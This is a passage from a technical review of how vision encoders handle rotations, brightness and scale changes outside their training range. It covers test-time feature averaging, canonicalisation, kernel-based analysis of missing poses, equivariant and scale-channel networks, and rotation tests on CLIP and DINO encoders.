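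Wang and colleagues repeated such tests for three kinds of transformation on CIFAR-10 and handwritten digits. Adding the consistency term improved accuracy on unseen transformations in ten of twelve comparisons. Four of those comparisons used contrast changes that also added a constant to the pixel values, so they changed the transformation as well as its parameter. *Toward Learning Robust and Invariant Representations with Alignment Regularization and Data Augmentation* (2022) also favours the squared distance after comparing several forms of the consistency term.

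Worst-case selection without a consistency term can reduce accuracy on ordinary images. In the ResNet34 experiment, accuracy on unrotated images was 74.7%, compared with 83.6% for a network trained without rotations. One possible reason is that the unrotated image was seldom the worst case, so training rarely used it. With the consistency term, which uses the original image at every step, accuracy was 87.1%. *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025) offers some support for this explanation. In its tests on image corruptions, adversarial attacks and domain shifts, augmentations that included images close to the original improved robustness most consistently, while those that did not rarely helped across different shifts.

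## Averaging features over transformed copies at test time

The gradient penalty and the consistency terms act during training. Foster and colleagues also proposed a method that leaves the trained encoder alone: encode several transformed copies of an image and use the average as its representation. They call this feature averaging. With $M$ independent draws $\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_M$ from the training distribution, the new representation is

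$$z^{(M)}(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} f(t(x,\alpha_m)).$$

Here $\alpha$ includes every random choice in the augmentation, so averaging also covers left–right flips, which have no derivative to penalise. The usual practice is to encode the untransformed image once. Foster and colleagues advise against averaging during training because it would weaken the signal that distinguishes similar from dissimilar representations and add encoder passes to every step.

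### Why averaging lowers the loss

For a fixed image and any direction $e$, the number $e\cdot z^{(M)}$ is the mean of $M$ independent numbers with the same distribution. Their variances add up, and dividing the sum by $M$ divides its variance by $M^2$:

$$\operatorname{Var}\big(e\cdot z^{(M)}\big) = \frac{1}{M^2}\cdot M\operatorname{Var}\big(e\cdot z^{(1)}\big) = \frac{1}{M}\operatorname{Var}\big(e\cdot z^{(1)}\big).$$

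Theorem 1 of Foster and colleagues extends this to task performance. For a fixed linear probe with squared error or the usual cross-entropy loss for classification, the expected loss with $M'$ copies is no higher than with $M$ copies whenever $M' \ge M$.

The proof relies on both losses being convex in the representation: the loss at an average of representations is at most the average of their losses, which is Jensen's inequality. Draw $M'$ copies and pick a random subset $A$ of $M$ of them. The subset's average $z_A$ has the same distribution as $z^{(M)}$. Averaging $z_A$ over all possible subsets gives $z^{(M')}$, because each copy is equally likely to be in the subset. Therefore

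$$\mathbb{E}\,\ell(z^{(M)},y) = \mathbb{E}\,\mathbb{E}_A\,\ell(z_A,y) \ge \mathbb{E}\,\ell(\mathbb{E}_A z_A,\,y) = \mathbb{E}\,\ell(z^{(M')},y).$$

For squared error the gain has an exact formula. If a probe's prediction for one image has mean $\mu$ and variance $s^2$ over $\alpha$, its expected error is

$$(y-\mu)^2 + \frac{s^2}{M}.$$

Ten copies remove 90% of the second term, and thirty more remove only another 7.5%. No number of copies reduces the first term.

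The theorem assumes a fixed probe, but with unlimited data the result also holds for a refitted one. The best probe for $M$ copies does at least as well on $M'$ copies, and the best probe for $M'$ copies does at least as well on them as the first probe.

Averaging can reduce accuracy even when it lowers the loss. Suppose a classifier is right when its score is positive, and an image scores 1 on 60% of its copies and −2 on the rest. A single copy gives the right answer 60% of the time. The mean score is −0.2, so averaging over many copies gives the wrong answer almost every time, even though the cross-entropy loss falls from 1.04 to 0.80. *Test-Time Augmentation for Pose-invariant Face Recognition* (2025) cites earlier work that found averaging sometimes turns correct predictions into incorrect ones.

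The theorem also compares averages only with averages over fewer transformed copies, not with the representation of the untransformed image. If one coordinate of the representation equals $c\alpha^2$ and $\alpha$ is uniform on $(-r,r)$, the coordinate is 0 for the untransformed image but averages $cr^2/3$ over the copies. If a probe were fitted on untransformed images, this offset would affect every prediction, however large $M$ was.

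### Results on unshifted data

Foster and colleagues averaged features over all the training transformations, including crops, and got higher accuracy than with untransformed images on both CIFAR datasets. This is a better result than the theorem guarantees. Averaging also reduced the error on Spirograph. Penalised encoders still outperformed plain ones at large $M$. The paper plots these results as curves but doesn't tabulate the values for each $M$.

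With the gradient penalty added, accuracy reached 94.9% and 75.1%, the highest published for contrastive learning on these datasets in 2020. AMDIM, an earlier contrastive method, had reached 91.2% and 70.2% with a larger encoder.

A second experiment separates the two contributions better. Foster and colleagues trained encoders on CIFAR-100 with MoCo v2, a later version of MoCo, and averaged features over 40 copies. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

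| Method | ResNet18 | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|
| MoCo v2 | 52.3 | 57.9 |
| With gradient penalty | 54.1 | 58.9 |
| With gradient penalty and averaging | 60.6 | 64.4 |

Averaging contributed 6.5 of the 8.3 points gained with ResNet18 and 5.5 of the 6.5 gained with ResNet50. The standard errors are at most 0.3 points, though the ResNet50 figures come from only two training runs. The comparison does not include averaging without the penalty, so some of the gain might depend on using both.

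An alternative to averaging features is to classify each copy separately and average the predicted probabilities. Foster and colleagues trained a classifier for this on $M$ transformed copies of each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, while the classifier for feature averaging was trained on one averaged representation per image. Accuracy was about the same, but averaging probabilities gave a clearly worse loss, with and without the gradient penalty.

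Foster and colleagues say Theorem 1 explains this difference, but the theorem does not rank the two methods. Suppose a fixed two-class classifier gives the correct class log-odds of 4 on one copy and −1 on another. Averaging the features gives a loss of 0.20, compared with 0.47 for averaging the probabilities. If the log-odds are 1 and −4 instead, feature averaging does worse, with a loss of 1.70 compared with 0.98. Feature averaging does better when the classifier is more confident on the copies it gets right than on those it gets wrong, which was presumably the more common case on CIFAR-10.

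The gains from averaging on Spirograph do not carry over to deployment. There, the program redraws each curve $M$ times from its known factors, changing the pen distance and colours each time. A deployed system has only the finished picture and cannot redraw it. The extra drawings also add information, because different pen distances trace different curves from the same wheel. Averaging over them is more like averaging over $M$ photographs of an object than over $M$ processed copies of one photograph.

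### When the image arrives already transformed

Foster and colleagues report no separate test of feature averaging under a parameter shift, and their results on unshifted data may not extend to shifted data. Suppose a camera delivers an image brightened by a factor of 1.8, and the system averages features over copies scaled by further factors from $U(0.6, 1.4)$. Ignoring clipping, the copies have effective factors between 1.08 and 2.52. A copy falls within the trained range only if its own factor is below $1.4/1.8 = 0.78$, which happens in 22% of draws. Half of the copies are brighter than the delivered image. For an image darkened to 0.4, the effective factors run from 0.24 to 0.56, and no copy reaches the trained range.

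The $1/M$ rule also fails here, because all copies share the unknown transformation that the image came with. Let the image arrive with angle $\alpha_0$, let the system add further angles $\alpha_m$, and let a projection of the representation respond linearly, $F = c\alpha$. After averaging, its variance is

$$c^2\left(\operatorname{Var}(\alpha_0) + \frac{\operatorname{Var}(\alpha_m)}{M}\right).$$

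Encoding the image as it arrived gives $c^2\operatorname{Var}(\alpha_0)$, which is lower for every finite $M$. Averaging helps only if the response is nonlinear. For $F = c\sin(k\alpha)$, averaging over added angles uniform on $(-r,r)$ multiplies the response by $\sin(kr)/(kr)$, so it shrinks responses that vary quickly with $\alpha$ but leaves those that vary slowly almost unchanged.

Averaging features over an entire group of transformations gives exact invariance. For example, all rotated versions of an image have the same orbit, so their averages over all angles are the same, apart from the effects of interpolation and lost corners. But if the encoder was trained on rotations within ±15°, only one angle in twelve lies in its trained range, and the average consists mostly of representations it was never trained to produce. Kim, Kaba and colleagues (2026) raise the same objection to group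 averaging in *Inverting Data Transformations via Diffusion Sampling*.

How bad can the unfamiliar copies be before averaging does harm? *Can One-Shot Test-Time Data Augmentation Help with Generalization?* (2026) answers this for two classes, by splitting the change in risk into an accuracy gap and a diversity term. Let $e$ be the error rate on the original images, $e_A$ the error rate on one augmented copy of each, and $d$ the share of images on which the two predictions disagree. Averaging the two predicted labels, coded as 1 and −1, then changes the risk by

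$$\frac{e_A - e}{2} - \frac{d}{4},$$

where the risk counts a tie as a quarter of an error. With two classes the predictions disagree only if exactly one is wrong, so $d$ cannot exceed $e + e_A$. It follows that averaging can lower the risk only if $e_A < 3e$. A classifier with 5% errors on the original images gains nothing from copies on which it makes 15% errors or more.

*I Can't Believe TTA Is Not Better* (Medeiros, 2026) averaged predictions over augmented copies on three medical image datasets with four network architectures. Accuracy was almost always lower than with a single pass, by as much as 31.6 points for a ResNet-18 on pathology images, and adding more copies lowered it further. The one exception was a 1.6% gain on dermatology images. Medeiros attributes the losses mainly to differences between the augmented copies and the training images. Intensity changes reduced accuracy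 less than geometric ones, and including the original image only partly offset the losses.

Giving the original image a large weight is safer. *Test-Time Augmentation for Pose-invariant Face Recognition* gives the representation of the real photograph a weight of 0.75 and combines it with representations of synthetic views of the face in other poses, weighted 0.25. This raised the accuracy of two versions of one network by 0.83 and 0.65 points, to 95.40% and 95.28%, on a benchmark with large differences in pose. Accuracy on four other benchmarks changed by at most 0.13 points.

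### Undoing the transformation first

A system can instead try to undo the transformation and encode a single corrected image. This is called canonicalisation. In its test-time form, the system searches a set $\Lambda$ of parameters for

$$\hat\alpha = \arg\min_{\alpha\in\Lambda}\ \operatorname{score}(t(x,\alpha)),$$

where the score is low for images that look like ordinary training data, and then encodes $t(x,\hat\alpha)$. If the transformations form a group and the score has one minimum on each orbit, every image in the orbit leads to the same corrected image. The encoder's output is then invariant, even if the encoder itself is not.

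For the image brightened by 1.8, a successful search finds a factor of about 0.56. This restores every pixel that was below 0.56 in the original, but pixels clipped to 1 all end up at 0.56 because clipping is not invertible. *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception* (Singhal, Feng and colleagues, 2025) limits its guarantee of invariance to invertible transformations.

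Two studies compare canonicalisation with averaging predictions over rotated copies. Singhal and colleagues tested CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, on images rotated in steps of 45°. In *Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring* (2026), Lindner, Schmidt and colleagues tested a ResNet50 on SI-Score, a dataset of objects pasted onto new backgrounds at random angles. Accuracy is in per cent.

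| Network and dataset | No correction | Averaging | Canonicalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, CIFAR-10 | 65.4 | 82.8 | 93.7 |
| CLIP, CIFAR-100 | 50.6 | 61.7 | 76.2 |
| CLIP, STL-10 | 93.4 | 96.6 | 97.5 |
| ResNet50, SI-Score | 48.0 | 54.9 | 60.7 |

Averaging helped in all four cases, but canonicalisation helped more. Canonicalisation depends heavily on how the candidates are scored. Lindner and colleagues got 60.7% by measuring how far each candidate's features lay from those of stored training images of the predicted class. A score computed from the classifier's outputs gave only 48.3%, although Singhal and colleagues used such a score successfully with CLIP.

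Singhal and colleagues also tested colour shifts, multiplying the three colour channels by random factors. Canonicalisation raised CLIP's accuracy by 9.9 points on average and by nearly 15 for the larger shifts. For contrast changes, the corresponding gains were 4.1 and nearly 12 points. These tests cover wide ranges, but CLIP learned from internet images with no fixed parameter distribution, so they do not show what happens just outside a known training range. The colour search took 35 evaluations and about five seconds per image.

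Correcting an image that needs no correction can reduce accuracy. On ImageNet, Singhal and colleagues' method raised a ResNet50's accuracy on rotated images from 49.0% to 62.4% but lowered it on upright images from 73.3% to 64.4%. At those rates, the method improves overall accuracy only if at least 40% of the images come from the rotated set. For CLIP, which lost 1.9 points on upright images and gained 6.9 on rotated ones, the threshold is about 22%. Lindner and colleagues reduce the loss by searching for a correction only if the incoming image's score exceeds a threshold, and keeping the result only if the score improves. This preserved most of the accuracy on untransformed images but skipped some images that needed correction.

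The search also needs a range fixed in advance. Lindner and colleagues searched the same ranges of rotation, shear and scale they had used to make their transformed test sets, which favours the method. Even so, retraining with augmentation over those ranges worked much better. On transformed handwritten digits (MNIST), retraining reached 98.7%, compared with 89.8% for canonicalisation with a network trained without augmentation. On EMNIST, which adds letters, the figures were 82.1% and 56.1%. Canonicalisation is therefore mainly useful when retraining is impractical.

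A more thorough search does not always improve accuracy, because the lowest score can belong to the wrong pose. In one comparison on MNIST, Lindner and colleagues found that a coordinate-by-coordinate search came closer to the minimum score than random search with local refinement, but led to fewer correct classifications (57.0% against 59.9%). *Adaptive Canonicalization with Application to Invariant Anisotropic Geometric Networks* (2025) points out that Singhal and colleagues' method is not guaranteed to be continuous, so a small change in the input may abruptly change the selected view.

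Averaging and canonicalisation can be combined. Kim and colleagues assign each possible transformation a probability according to how plausible the corrected image is, and show how to average predictions over draws from that distribution. A flat distribution gives ordinary group averaging, and one concentrated on a single transformation gives canonicalisation. In practice they use the most plausible draw.

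Singhal and colleagues tested averaging over the best-scoring views of an object, using 60 generated views of each object and starting viewpoints that ranged from easy to difficult. Mean accuracy across the viewpoints was 76.4% when averaging over ten random views, 79.5% with the single best-scoring view, and 84.5% when averaging over the ten best-scoring views. From the most difficult viewpoint, ten random views gave 63.7%, the single best-scoring view gave 61.6%, and the ten best-scoring views gave 71.3%.

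## Rotations and scales outside the trained range

In Wang and colleagues' tests, networks trained only on clockwise rotations lost much of their accuracy on anticlockwise ones, regardless of the training method. A network might do better if it had seen some objects at every angle and only had to apply what it learned to the others.

### One missing pose

Perin and Deny (2024), in *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, tested this idea on the handwritten digits in MNIST. They made $N$ rotated copies of each image, at multiples of $360°/N$, and removed the upright copies of one class from training, for instance all the upright 5s. With eight angles, the training data lacked one of the 80 combinations of digit and angle.

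Perin and Deny trained a multilayer perceptron, which consists of fully connected layers; a convolutional network; and a vision transformer, which splits the image into patches and relates them to one another. Accuracy on ordinary test images closely followed training accuracy. On the missing pose, accuracy was considerably lower for all three networks, and training for more than 1,000 epochs did not raise it. Average accuracy over all digits and angles would hardly reveal the problem, since getting every upright 5 wrong would lower it by only about 1.25 points.

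Accuracy on the missing pose rose with the number of angles, and with enough angles the networks classified it correctly. This doesn't show that they had learned the rule, because resemblance to the training images could be enough. The nearest training copies of a 5 are 45° from upright with eight angles, but less than 6° with 64.

### A ratio that predicts success

Perin and Deny explain these results with the theory of very wide networks. As a network's layers become infinitely wide, training it by gradient descent becomes equivalent to kernel regression. The kernel $k(x,x')$ measures the similarity between two images, and can be thought of as how far a small training step on $x'$ moves the network's output for $x$. The architecture fixes this kernel before training begins. The network's prediction for a new image is a weighted sum of its similarities to the training images.

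Take one image from each of two classes, rotate each to $N$ angles, and label the copies 1 and −1 by class. Arrange the $2N$ copies in a circle so that the classes alternate, and let $K$ be the matrix of all their similarities. If one copy is missing from training, a standard identity gives the error of kernel regression on it:

$$y_i - \hat y_i = \frac{[K^{-1}y]_i}{[K^{-1}]_{ii}}.$$

Now suppose that each row of $K$ is the row above shifted by one place, so that similarity depends only on how far apart two copies are on the circle. The eigenvectors of $K$ are then waves around the circle. The alternating labels are the wave of highest frequency, with eigenvalue $\lambda_N$, so $K^{-1}y = \lambda_N^{-1}y$. Every diagonal entry of $K^{-1}$ equals the average of the inverse eigenvalues, which leaves

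$$\varepsilon = \frac{\lambda_N^{-1}}{\langle \lambda^{-1}\rangle}.$$

The prediction is $(1-\varepsilon)$ times the correct label, so the missing copy gets the right sign if $\varepsilon < 1$.

A case with two angles per class is small enough to work out by hand. Each copy has similarity 1 to itself, $b$ to the other copy of the same image, and $a$ to each of the two copies from the other class. The similarity matrix then has eigenvalues $1+2a+b$, $1-b$ (twice) and $\lambda_N = 1-2a+b$.

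| Similarity to the other class, $a$ | Similarity to own rotated copy, $b$ | Error $\varepsilon$ | Missing copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.66 | misclassified |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.82 | correct |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0 | correct, with no error |

In the top row, the missing copy is more similar to the other class than to its own rotated version, and kernel regression misclassifies it. The last row shows the limit as $b$ approaches 1. The eigenvalue $1-b$ goes to zero, its inverse grows without bound, and the error goes to zero. This limit is exact invariance, where rotating an image does not change its similarity to any image.

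Real digits don't alternate so neatly, so Perin and Deny averaged the entries along each diagonal of $K$ to force the pattern, a step they admit has no justification in advance. The resulting errors still tracked the exact ones across many pairs of rotated digits. For multilayer perceptrons, $\lambda_N$ grew roughly in proportion to the squared distance between the centres of the two orbits, and $\langle\lambda^{-1}\rangle$ in proportion to the inverse of the orbits' radius. A missing pose is therefore easy to classify if the two classes are far apart or if rotation changes the image little, as with a nearly round 0.

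### Why the other digits do not help

On this account, complete sets of rotations for the other digits only add more similarities to the sum. The kernel was fixed before training, so no amount of data can make an upright 5 more similar to a rotated 5. Perin and Deny's approximation for ten classes compares the missing pose with each of the other classes in turn. It reproduced how a trained perceptron's accuracy rises with the number of angles, and neither curve had the sudden jump one would expect if the network had learned the rule.

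Convolution alone does not solve the problem, even for translations. Perin and Deny prove that if a convolutional network ends in a fully connected layer, its kernel generally still differs between shifted copies of an image. If the network averages its feature maps over all positions before the final layer, the kernel is constant over all shifts and the error on a missing position is zero. This averaging gives no guarantee for rotations, but an architecture can help with a transformation it wasn't designed for. Errors on rotated digits were still remarkably low, perhaps because rotated copies share local structure.

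The theory assumes infinite width, so it leaves open whether a real network could learn a better kernel. Perin and Deny cite Fort and colleagues (2020), who found that a finite network's kernel changes quickly in the first few epochs and becomes better suited to the task. In Perin and Deny's experiments, finite networks behaved much as the theory predicted. But the direct comparison for ten classes used a perceptron with two hidden layers and only 13 original images per class, because computing the exact kernel for more took too much computation. With several images per class, the theory was also better at predicting the relative difficulty of datasets than the size of the errors. These networks were all trained on labeled digits, a very different setting from a contrastive encoder trained on millions of photographs.

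The theory also concerns a single missing pose with trained poses on both sides, whereas a parameter shift usually removes a whole range of angles for every class at once. Perin and Deny's formula extends to several missing poses but becomes harder to interpret. But with a range missing, the nearest training copies would be further away, so resemblance should help less.

### Trained rotations on unfamiliar images

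Invariance could also fail to carry over to new images when the angles are familiar. Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant*, measured this directly on the representations. For a group $G$ of rotations, let $\bar f(x)$ be the average representation over the orbit of $x$. Their measure is

$$E = \frac{1}{M}\,\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_{r\in G}\,\|f(r\cdot x)-\bar f(x)\|,$$

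where $M$ is the average distance between the representations of different images. A lower value means more invariance. Dividing by $M$ serves the same purpose as the normalisation in Foster and colleagues' penalty.

Kvinge and colleagues used the eight rotations by multiples of 45°. They trained ten ordinary convolutional networks and ten networks with built-in rotation equivariance on randomly rotated digits, and all twenty reached more than 98% accuracy. The equivariant networks were more invariant by the measure above, but the ordinary networks were more invariant when cosine similarity replaced the distance. A likely reason is that the equivariant networks kept rotated copies closer together, while the ordinary ones pushed different images further apart.

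Kvinge and colleagues then applied the same networks to images from other datasets. The representations of the ordinary trained networks were far more invariant than those of untrained networks, and those of the equivariant networks were only slightly more invariant than the ordinary ones. The researchers conclude that invariance learned from augmentation carries over mildly to out-of-distribution images.

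Some of the apparent invariance on very different images may be insensitivity to the input. Measured by predicted class probabilities, the untrained networks were the most invariant, because their outputs hardly respond to the input. Training also covered the test rotations, so these results apply to new images at familiar angles and give no evidence about unseen angles. The discussion of the costs of invariance covers images that drift away from the training data.

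### Augmentations that seven methods had and had not used

Gwilliam and Shrivastava (2022), in *Beyond Supervised vs. Unsupervised*, compared how larger encoders respond to transformations they were and weren't trained with. They used seven ResNet50 encoders pretrained on ImageNet, one with labels and six without (SimCLR, MoCo v2, Barlow Twins, SimSiam, SwAV and DeepCluster v2). All seven were trained with left–right flips, but only the six unsupervised encoders were trained with colour changes and blurring. None were trained with rotations or upside-down flips.

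To measure invariance, Gwilliam and Shrivastava computed the similarities between all pairs of images in a sample, first for the original images and then for the augmented ones. They measured how well the two sets of similarities agreed using linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), where 1 is perfect agreement. The unsupervised encoders were invariant to the augmentations they had trained on, though SwAV and DeepCluster, which group images into clusters, were somewhat less so. The unsupervised encoders also tended to be somewhat more invariant than the supervised one to rotations and upside-down flips. Contrastive and similar training may therefore make encoders slightly more invariant to transformations they weren't trained on.

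However, CKA does not detect every change that could make a fixed probe fail. If rotating the images moved every representation by the same vector, or turned them all about a common point, the similarities would not change and CKA would still be 1. The results are therefore more informative about refitted probes than about a deployed system.

In a related experiment, Kvinge and colleagues compared how invariant four encoders were to left–right flips alone. The SimCLR encoder, the only one trained with a contrastive loss, was clearly the most invariant. An encoder trained with DINO, which also needs no labels, was not consistently more invariant than the two trained with labels, so training without labels is evidently not enough to make an encoder more invariant.

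### Sharing weights over a group of rotations

An architecture can guarantee invariance to a finite group by applying the same network to every rotated copy of an image and pooling the results. If $\varphi$ is the network, define

$$F(x) = \max_{r\in G}\varphi(r\cdot x).$$

Pooling with a maximum or an average gives an invariant result for the same reason as feature averaging over a whole group. But here pooling also happens during training, so $\varphi$ is trained on all the copies it will receive at test time.

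Equivariant layers achieve the same result with less repetition by rotating the filters instead of the image. The first layer applies each filter at every orientation in the group. When the image rotates by one step, each response map rotates with it and moves to the next orientation. Later layers share weights across orientations and preserve this pattern until a final pooling step discards the orientation. The equivariant networks in Kvinge and colleagues' experiments work this way, with eight orientations.

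The guarantee covers only the angles in the group. With eight orientations, an image can be up to 22.5° away from the nearest one, and the network has to learn to tolerate the difference. In tests by Yang and colleagues, a network with built-in quarter turns did worse on rotations up to 30° than an ordinary network with a consistency term, but the guarantee covered none of the rotated images, because the only multiple of 90° in that range is 0°.

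Even for angles in the group, invariance is exact only if the rotation maps the pixel grid onto itself, as quarter turns do. Rotating a square image by 45° within its frame requires interpolation and cuts off 17% of the image's area at the corners. Kvinge and colleagues found that equivariance weakened as images passed through more layers, particularly in networks designed to be equivariant, and they suspect this is because interpolation artefacts accumulate.

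### Scale channels and unseen sizes

Scale is harder to build into a network than rotation, because repeated enlargement never returns to the original image. Jansson and Lindeberg (2021), in *Scale-invariant scale-channel networks*, applied one network to copies of the image at a limited set of sizes and took the maximum or average of the outputs. Each copy is processed in its own scale channel. If an object doubles in size, each channel receives what a neighbouring channel, tuned to half the size, received before. The outputs shift along the row of channels, and the pooled result stays the same unless an important output shifts past either end.

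Every channel processes a central window of the same size in pixels. In an enlarged copy, this window covers a small part of the picture in fine detail, and in a reduced copy it covers a large part coarsely. Jansson and Lindeberg call this foveated processing, after the fovea, the central area of sharp vision in the eye.

The main test used MNIST digits in frames of 112 × 112 pixels, at sizes from half to eight times the original. Each network was trained on 50,000 digits, either all of a single size (1, 2 or 4 times the original) or of sizes spread between 1 and 4, and tested over the whole range. The table gives average accuracy in per cent over three ranges of test size, for an ordinary convolutional network and for one that averages over 17 scale channels.

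| Network | Training size | Test sizes ½ to 1 | Test sizes 1 to 4 | Test sizes 4 to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 88.26 | 50.78 | 11.85 |
| Ordinary | 2 | 27.87 | 79.88 | 26.08 |
| Ordinary | 4 | 11.45 | 54.35 | 82.59 |
| Ordinary | 1 to 4 | 88.23 | 99.09 | 73.98 |
| Scale channels | 1 | 99.15 | 99.27 | 90.82 |
| Scale channels | 2 | 99.14 | 99.36 | 96.55 |
| Scale channels | 4 | 98.78 | 99.31 | 96.61 |
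| Scale channels | 1 to 4 | 99.20 | 99.40 | 96.50 |

Across the three single training sizes, accuracy on test sizes between 1 and 4 averaged 99.32% with scale channels and 61.67% without. The ordinary network's accuracy dropped sharply once the test size differed from the training size by more than a factor of about 1.4. The scale-channel network had fewer weights (about 70,000, against 90,000), so greater capacity does not explain its advantage.

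Training the ordinary network on a range of sizes fixed the problem only inside that range. On sizes 4 to 8, the network trained on sizes 1 to 4 scored 73.98%, while the network trained only on size 4 scored 82.59%. Digits near size 4 made up only a small part of the first network's training data, which probably explains the difference. Jansson and Lindeberg also tested training on sizes 1 to 2 or 2 to 4, and again found no improvement beyond the trained range.

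Sharing weights across channels was not enough without pooling their outputs. Jansson and Lindeberg instead fed the outputs of all channels into an ordinary fully connected layer. After training on one size, this network's accuracy on sizes 1 to 4 was 59.00%, slightly below the ordinary network, because the layer's weights for channels tuned to unseen sizes had received no useful training signal. The same design reached 99.33% when trained and tested on sizes 1 to 4.

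The range of sizes the network can handle depends on the channels rather than on the training data. When the network was trained only on size 2, adding channels widened the range over which accuracy stayed high. Reducing the ratio between neighbouring channels from 2 to 1.4 improved accuracy noticeably, but reducing it further made little difference. At sizes above 4, the digit may not fit in the frame, which accounts for at least some of the lower accuracy in the last column.

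*Scale-covariant and scale-invariant Gaussian derivative networks* (2020) reports similar limits for an eight-channel network whose filters are derivatives of Gaussian functions of different widths. The network performed well on digits of unseen sizes between 1 and 4. Below that range, the pixel grid is too coarse for accurate filtering, and above it, parts of the digit leave the frame.

Photographs are a harder test. Jansson and Lindeberg trained networks on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and tested them at scales from ½ to 2. At half size, an ordinary network reached about 40% accuracy, and a network with scale channels reached above 70%. At double size, the figures were about 30% and about 50%. The improvements are large, but accuracy still varies widely with scale. Rescaling removes information that no architecture can recover. Halving a CIFAR image leaves a quarter of its pixels, surrounded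 by a mirrored border, and doubling it pushes three quarters of the picture out of the frame.

### Random crops and the apparent size of objects

Touvron, Vedaldi and colleagues (2019) showed in *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy* that the usual way of cropping ImageNet photographs makes objects look larger in training than at test time. In training, the program enlarges a random rectangle of the picture to 224 × 224 pixels. At test time, it shrinks the whole picture until the shorter side is about 256 pixels and cuts out the central 224 × 224.

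Suppose that the picture and the training crop are square, and that the crop's side is a fraction $\sigma$ of the picture's. The ratio of an object's test size to its training size is then

$$\frac{r_{\text{test}}}{r_{\text{train}}} \approx 1.15\,\sigma.$$

Training draws $\sigma^2$, the crop's share of the area, uniformly from about 0.08 to 1, so $\sigma$ lies between 0.28 and 1. On average, an object's size at test time is about 0.80 times its training size, and for the smallest crops it is only a third. About a quarter of training crops enlarge the picture less than the test procedure does. The test magnification is therefore near the lower end of the trained range but still inside it, so the shift changes how often each scale occurs without introducing new scales.

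The simplest remedy is to enlarge the test images. Touvron and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 trained at 224 pixels on larger and smaller test crops of the same part of the picture:

| Side of test crop (pixels) | 128 | 224 | 256 | 288 | 320 | 384 | 448 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy (%) | 65.4 | 77.0 | 78.0 | 78.4 | 78.3 | 77.7 | 76.6 |

Accuracy peaked at 288 pixels, where objects are $288/224 = 1.29$ times as large as in the standard test. This raises the average ratio from 0.80 to 1.03, and a value so close to 1 supports the explanation. Compared with the peak, accuracy was 1.8 points lower at 448 pixels and 13 points lower at 128, but a smaller crop also removes detail.

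Larger crops also change the distribution of the classifier's inputs from the one it was trained on, because the network averages its final feature maps over more positions. Touvron and colleagues corrected this by briefly retraining the last layers at the test resolution. Accuracy then reached 79.0% at 384 pixels, the new best crop size. Retraining only the classifier, which is close to refitting a probe on a frozen encoder, gave 78.9% and recovered most of the accuracy lost to the change of resolution at 384 pixels.

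Contrastive encoders, including those of Foster and colleagues, also train on random crops. Averaging features over random crops presents objects to the encoder at the sizes it was trained on, which might account for part of the accuracy gain from averaging on CIFAR. A comparison with a single enlarged test image would help separate the effect of object size from that of averaging.

### Large pretrained encoders in 2025 and 2026

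Those experiments used networks that are small by current standards. Widely used encoders now include the CLIP family, which is trained with captions, and the DINO family, whose recent versions DINOv2 and DINOv3 learn from images alone. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) measured the cosine similarity between representations of images before and after rotation for CLIP, DINOv2, SigLIP (also trained with captions) and the vision encoder of Qwen2.5-VL, a model that processes both images and text. Similarity fell in all four as the angle grew, most steeply for DINOv2, while SigLIP and Qwen2.5-VL kept relatively high similarity.

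The decline with angle clearly shows that none of these encoders is invariant to rotation. The ranking of the encoders is less certain, because cosine similarities are not directly comparable across them. If an encoder gives even unrelated photographs a similarity of 0.8, then 0.9 between an image and its rotated copy is weak evidence of invariance. Dividing the distance between an image and its rotated copy by the typical distance between different images, as Kvinge and colleagues did, would make the comparison fairer.

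*What DINO saw* (2026) measured the effect on a task in which a linear probe on frozen DINOv2 features labelled each region of a photograph with the object it belonged to. The score was the overlap between predicted and true regions, from 0 to 1. To test rotation, the experimenters turned the image by 90°, computed the features, turned the feature map back and applied the same trained probe. The score fell from 0.762 to 0.456. Flipping images upside down reduced it to 0.476, but shifting them sideways with wrap-around barely changed it, to 0.760.

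The difficulty with rotated images must lie at least partly in how the encoder represents the content of the patches, because it persists when the positional encodings, which give a vision transformer the position of each patch, are removed or replaced. A variant without them scored 0.436 on rotated images, and one with a different encoding scored 0.445. The probe was fixed, however, so the scores do not show how much information survives.

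*Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems* (2025) fitted probes at different layers of CLIP, DINOv2, DINOv3 and a standard vision transformer to test mental rotation, the task of deciding whether two pictures show the same object in different orientations. On tasks with rotated text, all the models held the necessary information in earlier layers, but only CLIP and DINOv3 kept it in their final layers. An encoder can therefore lose useful information about rotated objects between its middle layers and its output, and a probe on the output alone would miss that information.

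Newer encoders do better on photographs taken under unusual conditions. *DINOv3* (2025) reports 79.0% accuracy with a linear classifier on ObjectNet, compared with 66.4% for DINOv2. ObjectNet contains photographs of household objects that vary in angle, viewpoint and background. Because these vary together and the DINOv3 encoder is much larger, the gain doesn't show that DINOv3 handles rotation better. People may still have an advantage. Perin and Deny cite Ollikka and colleagues (2025), who found that humans outperformed state-of-the-art networks and most vision-language models at recognising objects in unusual poses.

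As of October 2026, there seems to be no comparable test for the CLIP and DINO families that enlarges and shrinks objects in steps. Such a test would not be difficult to run. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) already uses label-free measures to test how stable CLIP and DINOv2 representations are under changes such as JPEG compression. Applying those measures to resized objects would show how quickly the representations change, and testing a fixed probe at each size would show how much accuracy drops as a result.

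## Synthetic datasets with held-out ranges of a factor

Photographs rarely come with a record of an object's size or orientation, so removing every large object from a photographic training set would take a lot of measuring. In a rendered dataset such as Spirograph, every factor is known, so experimenters can withhold a range of one factor and know how far each test image lies outside the trained range. Foster and colleagues shifted only Spirograph's nuisance parameters, but the studies below also withhold values of the factor that the network must predict.

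### Predicting a factor and ignoring it

When a test object has a size never seen in training, a network that predicts size has to give a new answer, while a shape classifier has to give the same answer it would give for that shape at a familiar size. Only shape classification calls for invariance to size, and an encoder can succeed at either task while failing at the other.

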